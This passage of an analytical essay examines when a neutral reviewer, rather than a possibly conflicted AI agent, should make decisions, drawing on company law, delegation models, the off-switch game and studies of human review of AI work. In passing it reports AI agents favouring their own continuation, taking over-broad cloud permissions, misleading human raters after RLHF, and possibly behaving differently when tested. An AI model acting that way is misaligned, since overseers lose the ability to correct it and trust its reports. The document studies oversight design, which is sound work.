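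Anthropic removed a lot from METR's report before publication. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the reasons for the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons may be sound, but Anthropic has a stake in the decision, and outsiders can't judge the removed material without seeing it.

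These measurements bear on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the company appears to have crossed it already. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy. METR has supplied evidence, but Anthropic still judges whether it has crossed the threshold, and it has a stake in the answer.

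Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to its systems and data comparable to that of its employees. Their access should give them better evidence than any single review. But access alone doesn't give an evaluator the power that the neutral directors have in Delaware to refuse a deal.

### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's public Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values OpenAI reorganised the document around: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

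The revision also added what Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes as explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model must actively support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, make its actions easy to follow, and report any sign that oversight has broken down.

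This rule comes close to reserving shutdown decisions for people, since the model must not get in their way. It also directly forbids self-preservation where that would conflict with their decision. It has less effect on the mail-order firm's other decisions. An agent that recommends keeping itself, or approves its own payment code, isn't resisting oversight if the firm asked for its judgment. A duty to be honest applies to that judgment but doesn't require the firm to get it from someone else.

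Another passage in the Spec deals with the excuse in *Murad*, that the principals would have agreed if asked. OpenAI says that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines people's control by substituting its own judgment. The model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision. An agent would therefore have to ask the firm whether to keep it running, even if it was sure the firm would want to.

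The revised Spec also says that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. Under that rule, the mail-order firm's agent could not have a second agent approve a database change that the first agent may not approve itself.

Only some of these rules can be waived. OpenAI ranks its rules by who has authority to change them, and users can't override those at the highest level, called root. The revision moved the duty to control and communicate side effects from the root level to the user level. Thezvi regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. Company law also lets principals waive protections, but only with informed consent, and a user may not know what side effects an agent's work will have.

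The Spec's old list of risks separated misaligned goals from execution errors, much as *Mothew* separates a disloyal solicitor from a careless one. The new list puts both under failures originating with the model. Thezvi would have kept them separate. A single category makes sense for a developer that must fix every failure, but it doesn't help a firm decide which matters to keep from an agent that is otherwise good at its job.

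Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, which thezvi contrasts with the Spec because it emphasises character and virtue more than rules of action. This difference could affect how fairly Claude assesses its own copies and successors, but neither approach changes who makes the assessment. A developer that asks Claude to judge its successor relies on Claude's character, just as a board would rely on the manager's character if it let him price his own field.

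Both documents also come from companies with stakes of their own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an earlier account of the Spec, lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" among its three goals. It explains that this opening statement of goals is not meant as a direct instruction to the model. The disclosure is useful, but the firm can't tell from it whether the goal affects the agent's advice.

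CNA reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A written rule works only as well as the model's training, so the mail-order firm still has to use the agent's permissions to reserve decisions for itself. The Spec is more useful for decisions the firm forgot to list, because an agent trained to support oversight may stop and ask about them.

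## Models of when a neutral reviewer should replace a better-informed agent

When the mail-order firm takes a decision away from its agent, it gives that decision to someone who probably knows less about it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far off the agent's judgment is and how much the reviewer knows. Economists have long modelled the same trade-off for managers and their subordinates, and the simplest version needs only a little algebra.

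### Bias against ignorance

Suppose the firm must decide how much of a $10,000 monthly budget to spend on the monitoring service. The right amount, as a fraction of the budget, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent has read the server logs and knows the right amount exactly. But its developer sells monitoring, and the agent aims too high by a fixed fraction of the budget, its bias b. If b is 0.1, it overspends by $1,000. The firm's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

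If the firm leaves the decision to the agent, the error is always b and the loss is b², or 0.01 when b is 0.1. A neutral reviewer who knows nothing about servers does best by choosing the middle, $5,000. Her average squared error is then the variance of the uniform distribution, 1/12 or about 0.083. The firm gains by giving her the decision only if b² is greater than 1/12, which means the agent must overspend by more than about $2,900 every month (b above about 0.29).

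Most reviewers know something about the right amount. Let r be the share of its variation that the reviewer can explain, so r is 0 for the ignorant reviewer and 1 for one who knows as much as the agent. Her loss is (1 − r)/12, and she does better than the agent if r is greater than 1 − 12b².

| Agent's bias b | Monthly overspend | Share r the reviewer must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $500 | 0.97 |
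| 0.10 | $1,000 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | $2,000 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | $2,500 | 0.25 |

An r of 0.88 is a demanding standard because it requires a correlation of about 0.94 between the reviewer's estimates and the right amounts. Only experiments can show whether real reviewers come close. The model therefore supports the objection that neutral people may be unable to judge technical decisions, at least when the agent's bias is small.

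The reviewer's ignorance matters less when the range of possible right answers is narrow. If everyone knows that the right amount lies between $4,000 and $6,000, a reviewer who always picks $5,000 has an average loss of 0.0033, and she does better than an agent with a bias of 0.1 without reading any logs. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) gives the general result that a principal should hand control to a better-informed agent as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty.

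### Why the agent's advice does not rescue an ignorant reviewer

Under a rule based on section 144, the agent could still recommend an amount, but the reviewer would decide. In this model, that arrangement works less well than letting the agent decide.

If the reviewer believes whatever figure she hears, the agent adds $1,000 to the right amount and gets what it wants. If she knows about the bias, she subtracts $1,000. An agent that foresees this adds $2,000, she learns to subtract $2,000, and so on without end, so no exact figure is credible.

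Vaguer statements from a biased adviser can be credible. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such an adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. For the uniform case with squared errors, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the exact formula, in which each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it and b is the adviser's upward bias. When b is 0.1, at most two intervals fit, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. On a scale from $0 to $10,000, the reviewer hears "below $3,000" or "above $3,000" and chooses the midpoint, either $1,500 or $6,500.

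The agent has no reason to lie about this. If the right amount is exactly $3,000, the agent wants the firm to spend $4,000, which is $2,500 away from both midpoints. The agent prefers the lower midpoint if the right amount is below $3,000, and the higher midpoint if it is above.

The reviewer's average loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, which is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. The advice reduces her loss from 0.083, but the firm would lose only 0.01 by leaving the decision to the agent. Leaving it to the agent is better for every bias b that allows useful advice. With N intervals the reviewer's loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, and when N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², which is the loss from leaving the decision to the agent. Once b reaches 0.25, two intervals no longer fit and the agent's advice is worthless.

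Language models don't yet behave like the adviser in this theory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the right answer, a bias and a rule for scoring the outcome, and asked them for a message to the person deciding. The models typically reported the right answer plus their bias, rather than the vague intervals the theory predicts. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A reviewer who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the right answer almost perfectly, so advice from these models would make up for her lack of information.

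Relying on this would be risky, because the reasoning models could be strategically vague when prompted. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff hardly changed their messages, but a hint about the number of intervals did. With that hint, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the conditions. The researchers also knew the bias, because they had written it into the prompt. A reviewer who had to guess the bias, and subtracted 0.1 from the agent's advice when the bias was really 0.3, would still be wrong by $2,000.

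### When the size of the bias is unknown

Suppose that of all the agents in this position, 95% have a bias of 0.05 and 5% have a bias of 1.5, and the firm can't tell which kind it has. The average bias is about 0.12. A firm that squared this average would expect a loss of 0.015 and leave the decision to the agent. But the expected loss depends on the average of the squares:

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 1.5² = 0.0024 + 0.1125 ≈ 0.115

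This expected loss is more than 1/12, so the uninformed reviewer is now the better choice, even though 19 out of 20 agents would have decided far better than she does. Almost all of the expected loss comes from the rare, severely biased agent. With these two sizes of bias, the reviewer is the better choice whenever more than about 3.6% of agents are severely biased.

If the firm could tell the agents apart, it would take the decision away only from the severely biased ones, and its expected loss would be less than 0.007. Since it can't, it has to go by what it can see, such as whether the agent's developer sells monitoring services. This is a numerical version of Lord Eldon's reason for not inquiring into motives. The drawback of the rule is that the 19 nearly harmless agents lose the decision along with the severely biased twentieth.

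The 5% probability of a severe bias towards one option has to be justified by the agent's position, as does the presumption in fiduciary law. Neither the agent nor its developer has a stake in the choice of a database index, so the probability there would be close to zero, and the same formula would leave the choice to the agent. A critic who thinks that AI agents have no interests can accept the algebra and still dispute the 5%.

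The example is also more favourable to the reviewer than it looks. An agent with a bias of 1.5 would spend between $15,000 and $25,000 from a budget of $10,000. If the firm blocks any spending above $10,000, that agent will spend the whole budget every month, and its average loss falls from 2.25 to 1/3. The expected loss across both kinds of agent is then about 0.019, far below the ignorant reviewer's 0.083. The reviewer would do better only if severely biased agents made up more than about a quarter of the total. Squaring the errors also favours the reviewer. If the loss were proportional to the error, the average loss would be 0.12 for the agents and 0.25 for the ignorant reviewer, even without a spending limit.

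The argument from unknown bias works best where a rare bad decision would do disproportionate damage and the firm can't limit that damage beforehand. A monitoring budget is a poor example, and the agent's request for wider permissions is a much better one, because the permissions are what limit the damage the agent can do.

A firm may also have no idea which right answers are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges each rule by its worst result instead of its average. If the principal knows the bias, b, and must pick one fixed set of permitted choices, the best rule is full delegation when b is at most 0.5 and no delegation when it is higher. Judging by the worst result favours the agent by raising the threshold above 0.29. The threshold rises because the uninformed reviewer's loss is 1/4 when the right answer is at either end of the scale, three times her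 average loss.

Extreme caution about the agent has the opposite effect. He and colleagues also consider a principal who knows only that the agent's bias is capped at some level below 1. Her best rule is to treat every agent as if it had the largest possible bias, which resembles the fiduciary presumption.

The best rule that He and colleagues found, however, still leaves the agent some choice. It always offers the agent a default amount and sometimes, at random, also offers a range of much larger amounts. It never offers amounts just above the default, because a biased agent would pick those even when the default was about right. For a bias of 0.5, the default is about 0.41 and the worst-case loss is about 0.17, compared with a loss of 0.25 under either full delegation or none. The firm could run this as an approval stage, in which the agent either keeps the default or applies for a larger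 budget. But a lottery would decide the application, so the result is weak evidence about the value of a reviewer who reads it.

### The off-switch game

In the delegation model, the agent knows the right answer but wants something else. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines nearly the reverse, a robot that wants only what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. She knows what the action is worth to her.

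Suppose the mail-order firm's agent wants to install its new payment code. Installing it is worth +10 to the firm with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the agent can't tell which. Installing it without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 on average. A perfect reviewer would let good code through and stop bad code, which raises the average to 0.8 × 10, or 8. An agent that cared only about the firm would therefore ask, even without any threat of punishment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational human never makes the average outcome worse, and improves it whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

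If the reviewer misjudges a share e of good code and the same share of bad code, review is worth 8 − 12e. This falls to 4 when e is 1/3, so review is no longer worthwhile if she errs in more than a third of cases.

The value of review also depends on which mistakes the reviewer makes. If she blocks a share g of the good code and approves a share f of the bad, the value with review is 8 − 8g − 4f, which is better than no review only if 2g + f is less than 1. A reviewer who approves everything is right 80% of the time but adds nothing. One who catches half of the bad code is useful only if she blocks less than a quarter of the good. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis of the game, the human errs less often when more is at stake, an assumption that favours review more than a constant error rate would. Their example of a reviewer who should not have an off switch is a toddler travelling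 alone in a self-driving car.

The robot decides whether to ask, and its decision depends on how sure it is. Suppose the agent overrates its own work, as the models did in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, and puts the chance that the code is good at 0.99 when it is really 0.8. The reviewer errs in one case in ten. The agent calculates that going ahead is worth 9.7 and asking only about 8.9, so it doesn't ask. At the true probability, asking is worth 6.8 and going ahead is worth 4, so the firm loses 2.8 on average even though the agent is trying to act in its interest. This is another reason to build the approval requirement into the agent's permissions.

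However, this is an argument for oversight in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their game differs from economists' models of employers and employees because the human and the robot have no inherent conflict. Any conflict arises because nobody can write down in advance everything the human wants. In the game, decisions that affect the agent or its developer are treated like any others. The choice of index would also go to a reviewer if a bad index did enough harm and the reviewer were good enough. The bias from the delegation model is needed to explain why the conflict-of-interest rule covers some decisions and not others.

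The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption. In their example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant has written code for the task and knows only which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for version 1.0 is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Code for version 2.0 is worth −5 on version 1.0, which it crashes, and 5 on version 2.0.

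If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The human then knows that any request concerns new code, and the average value rises to 1.75. A perfectly loyal assistant should therefore sometimes act without permission, even though the human is rational.

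This doesn't justify letting a conflicted agent choose when to ask. The assistant in Garber and colleagues' model has exactly the same goals as the human, whereas an agent that favoured its developer could use the same freedom to keep awkward decisions away from the reviewer. A more useful result for the firm is that the human can decide alone without any loss if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. The knowledge gap therefore depends partly on how much of the agent's evidence the firm lets the reviewer see and whether she can understand it.

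### What the models leave out

Neither the basic delegation model nor the off-switch game accounts for the reviewer's time or the delay. In the payment example, if each review lowers the payoff by 1, the highest error rate at which review is still worthwhile falls from one in three to one in four. In the budget example, with a bias of 0.1, even a perfect review isn't worthwhile if it lowers the payoff by more than 0.01.

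The delegation model also lets the reviewer choose any amount she likes, but the engineer who reviews the payment code can usually only accept or reject it, as in the off-switch game. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) models this kind of choice, with the agent proposing a single option that the principal accepts or rejects. Economists disagree about how well a veto works. Dessein found that keeping one typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, replied that this does not hold in a reasonable model of the choice. The 0.29 threshold therefore may not apply to a reviewer who can only accept or reject.

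Both models cover a single decision. A firm that sets a monitoring budget every month could compare the spending with what the servers turned out to need to learn roughly how biased its agent is, but it gets much less practice at replacing the agent. The models also treat the reviewer's mistakes as unrelated to the agent's, which may be wrong if the reviewer is another AI system.

The mail-order firm still needs an estimate of b. It can't get one from the self-preservation rates that Migliarini and colleagues measured, because those rates show how often a model's choice changed with its role, not how much each change cost. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, suggests a better method. It treats an agent as a measured relation between inputs and outputs, without assuming the agent has intentions, and defines disloyalty as recommending more expensive products, on average,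 to users the agent infers to be rich. The firm could similarly give its agent the same server logs many times, changing only whether the developer or a competitor sells the monitoring service. The average difference in recommended spending would be an estimate of b in dollars.

A few such tests would expose an agent that overspent heavily every time, but they could easily miss one that did so in one decision out of twenty. The firm would need 59 independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing that agent overspend at least once. An agent that recognised the tests and behaved differently during them could pass them all.

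## Studies of whether neutral people can judge technical decisions

The mail-order firm can estimate its agent's bias, b, by testing the agent. It also needs to know r, how much of the variation in the right answer its reviewer can explain. The objection that neutral people can't judge technical decisions means that r is low. If an engineer who has only skimmed the payment code overrules the agent that wrote it, the firm may be replacing a biased decision with an uninformed one.

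Company boards have the same problem, since directors vote on mergers, factories and drug trials that they could not have planned themselves.

### What company law requires of neutral directors

Under section 144, neutral approval protects a manager only if the directors knew the material facts and were not grossly negligent. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved a sale they didn't understand. The chief executive had arranged to sell the company for $55 a share and explained the deal to them in about twenty minutes. They approved it at the end of a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement or asking for a valuation. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves, though nobody had accused them of fraud or self-dealing.

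Few directors could value a company on their own, so section 141(e) of Delaware's company law protects a director who relies in good faith on an expert. The director must reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. Trans Union's directors tried to use this defence for relying on their chief executive, but the court found that he was largely uninformed about the agreement. An engineer who approves the payment code based on the agent's own summary would be in a similar position, except that the agent may have detailed information about the code and still describe it badly.

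The directors face less personal risk today. Bell, Kristy and colleagues note in *Open for Business* that after *Van Gorkom*, the Delaware legislature let companies excuse their directors from personal liability for carelessness. But the manager still loses his protection under section 144 if the directors' approval was grossly negligent.

A committee that considers a controlling stockholder's deal must also have the power to refuse it. Such committees usually hire their own bankers and lawyers so they don't depend on advisers the stockholder chose. The mail-order firm could copy both arrangements. Its engineer could refuse a request because nobody had explained it to her satisfaction, and she could pay a database consultant whom neither the agent nor its developer had suggested. The consultant would be worth the fee for a choice between two models, which might come up once a year, but not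 for every change to the payment code.

### Outside directors and the cost of information

These rules assume that outsiders can learn enough to decide well. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested this assumption in *When are outside directors effective?* They studied a change in American regulations, made after a series of accounting scandals, that forced some firms to add outside directors while other firms already had enough. Simply comparing firms with many and few outside directors would have been misleading, because a firm may appoint outsiders when it is already in trouble. To estimate how hard it was to learn about each firm, the researchers used the number of stock analysts who followed it and the accuracy and consistency of the analysts' earnings forecasts.

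Adding outsiders improved performance at firms where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get. Duchin and colleagues connect this to theories in which well-informed outsiders restrain managers, while poorly informed ones may push the firm into unprofitable choices. They also found that firms tended to choose their boards as if they already knew this. If so, requiring every firm to have the same number of outsiders does the most harm to those that had good reasons for having few.

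The result supports the objection, though the study did not directly test conflict-of-interest rules. It measured the performance of the whole firm, and outside directors vote on strategy, budgets and dividends as well as on deals in which a manager has a stake. An outsider who is a poor judge of strategy could still be a better judge than the manager of how much the firm should pay for a field the manager owns, because the manager knows more about the field but has a reason to misuse that knowledge.

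An agent can hand over all its logs in seconds, but the engineer still has to find the relevant lines and understand them. The firm can reduce this work by requiring the agent to keep its records in a form she can search, and by choosing a reviewer who already works with the database.

### Telling the reviewer about the conflict

An even simpler option is to tell the reviewer about the agent's conflict and let her allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make matters worse. In their experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each had an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

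People didn't discount the biased advice enough, even when they knew how their adviser was paid. The advisers also exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed. They had a strategic reason to do so, since they could expect listeners to discount their figures, and the disclosure also seems to have made them feel morally free to exaggerate.

A made-up example shows how these two effects combine. Suppose an adviser recommends a budget $1,000 too high, and the listener, who doesn't know about the conflict, accepts it. After disclosing the conflict, the adviser recommends a budget $2,000 too high, and the listener subtracts $500. The error has grown from $1,000 to $1,500, even though the listener now knows about the conflict.

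Later experiments have not settled how common this is. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied the two motives for exaggeration separately. They also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice together remedied the listener's side of the problem. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave the advisers a reputation to protect. They too report that disclosure can aggravate the problem, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

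Other laboratory studies suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain co-wrote the original study, so he is not fully neutral in this dispute, but his point is relevant to software because an agent that favours its developer's service will usually give plausible reasons, which need not look like lies.

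Only part of the coin-jar result carries over to AI agents. We have no evidence that giving a warning makes a model more likely to exaggerate, and the models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly added their bias to the right answer without acting strategically. But the listener is still a person, so if an agent warns the engineer that its developer sells one of the monitoring services, she will probably discount its advice too little. A second recommendation from someone with nothing to sell would help her more than the warning.

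### How accurately people judge AI work

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on people checking AI answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model by rewarding the kind of answers people rate highly. The experiment tested whether this makes models more accurate or only more convincing.

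In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 people who checked its answers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In another task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and they could run it on their own examples.

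The training raised people's approval of the answers but hardly changed how many were correct. The students misjudged 31.3% of the programs before the training and 45.7% after it. In one version of the reading task, the error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The finding is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that bugs in the training set-up may explain much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question the general point that training a model to please its raters gives it an incentive to mislead them.

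Their criticism mainly affects the increase in errors. It applies less to the students' initial error rate, which was already high. They misjudged almost a third of the programs, close to the error rate at which review stopped being worthwhile in the off-switch example. However, the students were working under time pressure, and the model was small and is now long out of date. An engineer with more time should do better, but today's agents also write code that is harder to fault.

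By contrast, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the best-informed reviewers they could find. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The agents never saw the papers. The researchers who had written the papers then marked the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

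One agent's paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other's scored 1. Both reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and found the writing impenetrable. One pointed out that his agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

These reviewers understood the work well but were not fully disinterested. They had spent months answering the same questions by their own methods, and they knew that an AI system had written the work they were reviewing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also report that AI reviewing tools had raised many of the same criticisms, which makes it less likely that the reviewers were only defending their own methods.

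The objection about technical decisions assumes that the agent understands the matter best. In this study the agents did all the engineering without help, ran hundreds of experiments, and still misjudged whether they had answered the question. Someone can know every detail of a project and still judge its worth poorly. However, the evidence comes from two papers and a handful of runs. A mail-order firm also can't expect to find a reviewer who has already spent months on its problem.

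Experts without that preparation often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite trials in 2014 and 2021 in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees differed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. The trials measured consistency, not whether either committee was right, but they suggest that a single neutral expert's verdict on technical work is noisy, whoever did the work.

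### Attention when approvals become routine

In all of these studies, people set out to judge the work, but an engineer who has to approve an agent's actions during an ordinary day is usually trying to get something else done.

When Claude Code asks its user for permission to run a command, the user approves 97% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

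Anthropic ran a more informative experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

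In the payment-code example, a reviewer who stopped 13.6% of the bad code and 3% of the good would raise the average payoff only from 4 to about 4.3. At the 5% rate, the firm would do slightly better without her, even if her time cost nothing.

Anthropic has a stake in this result because it published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which also lets customers run its agent for longer. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so approving a command could not harm them. But even if people were three times as careful with their own systems, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

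The same page also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more hopeful. Some of those users probably just wanted something different, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy. But it shows that people don't approve everything an agent proposes, and that they reject plans more often than single commands.

A fall in the number of approvals can also mean that people are supervising differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of the same product. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that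 they had stopped checking each step and were watching for trouble instead. Watching for trouble may catch a failing program, but it is less likely to catch a choice that benefits the developer, because nothing visibly goes wrong.

Reviewers' habits also change over months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which somebody else normally reviews before it takes effect. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public software projects. The reviewers approved the agents' code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply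 become more lenient.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the agents would still inspect their code just as closely. But comments mostly point out faults, so better code would attract fewer of them even if reviewers inspected it just as closely, and developers did update these agents during the study. Yu and colleagues had no separate measure of the code's quality and don't claim to have established the cause.

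The volume of work also matters. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests with AI. By April 2026 the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without a comment stayed at around half.

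The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the earlier reviews had caught few serious faults, or the code needed less checking. He and colleagues warn that these measures are coarse and miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. The measures also would not reveal a conflict of interest. For example, a monitoring service that costs $1,000 a month too much may still work well, so no fault would prompt anyone to undo the purchase.

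People sometimes look at AI work at least as closely as human work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. But it also cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and the people involved were often steering the agent instead of reviewing its work independently. An engineer who told the agent how to write the payment code may know more than an outsider, but she is less independent because she would be judging some of her own decisions.

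Most of this evidence concerns people who approve a stream of routine actions. A conflict-of-interest rule would send far fewer decisions to a reviewer. Four of the five decisions in the mail-order firm's week affected the agent or its developer, whereas Anthropic says that people answering permission requests can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who work with coding agents, hypothesizes that people review less closely as requests accumulate in a session. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a narrow rule is better than a broad one even for safety, because each harmless request uses up attention that the engineer needs for the others.

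### Judging a decision without redoing the work

A supporter of the rule can reply that the reviewer doesn't have to know the right answer. Directors who approve the purchase of the manager's field find out who gains, ask what other sites the company considered, and get an independent valuation, all without surveying the land themselves. The engineer could likewise ask who benefits from the agent's recommendation, which alternatives it dropped, and whether anyone can check its claims.

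Finding out who benefits takes little technical skill. A contract and a price list may be enough, and a purchasing manager may judge the matter better than an engineer. This is the strongest part of the reply, because who benefits is what makes the agent's advice suspect.

Alternatives left out of a recommendation are much harder to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This result does not measure human ability, but a human reader faces the same difficulty, since a recommendation that leaves out the cheapest supplier can be accurate in every sentence.

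Unlike Litvak's reviewers, the engineer can look beyond the document. She can find an omitted quote in the agent's records, but not a supplier that the agent never contacted, so she could ask a colleague to spend an hour looking for other suppliers before either of them reads the agent's report. She could also have an AI assistant search the records, if she had reason to think it was neutral.

How much the reviewer needs to understand therefore depends largely on the quality of the available check. Mathematics is the most favourable case. A proof assistant is a program with a core, usually small, that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, whether the author was honest, biased or a machine, so even a reviewer who could never have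 found the proof can rely on it.

The reviewer still has to check that the formal definitions mean what they should and that the agent added no convenient assumptions. Suppose an agent claims to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If its formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the proof-checking program would accept a very short proof, since any even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers. Checking the definitions and assumptions takes some expertise, though far less than checking a proof of several hundred pages.

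Few business decisions can be checked this well, but some come closer than others. Tests that the agent can't access don't prove that the payment code is correct, but they don't depend on the agent's opinion of its own work. To choose between the agent and the rival model, the firm could give both the same jobs from last month and compare the results. Somebody would have to decide which jobs to include and how to weigh speed against cost. Those decisions could determine which one wins, so the firm should not leave them to the agent. Kirgis and colleagues similarly distinguish research tasks with a fixed score, which a program can mark, from open-ended questions, which need an expert's judgment.

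The agent's request for permission to change the live database without asking first is harder to judge. It may benefit nobody outside the firm, so the reviewer may learn nothing from a contract. Tests can show how well the agent has handled changes so far, but the agent made those changes knowing that an engineer would look at each one. The reviewer has to predict how the agent will use the new permission in situations neither has seen.

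She can still ask whether the request is wider than the job requires. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role that gives full administrative control of the cloud account. A person who knew what the role allowed could see the mismatch without knowing how to administer the system. She may not be able to tell from the role's name what it allows, but an independent adviser could explain that in a few minutes.

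A neutral reviewer who is unsure can refuse, as a committee of directors can, and the engineers then continue to approve each change. Refusing still has a drawback, because people stop reading routine approvals like these. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have the same effect. These users gave their agents wide permissions to avoid interruptions, perhaps without ever considering how much the agents should be allowed to do overall.

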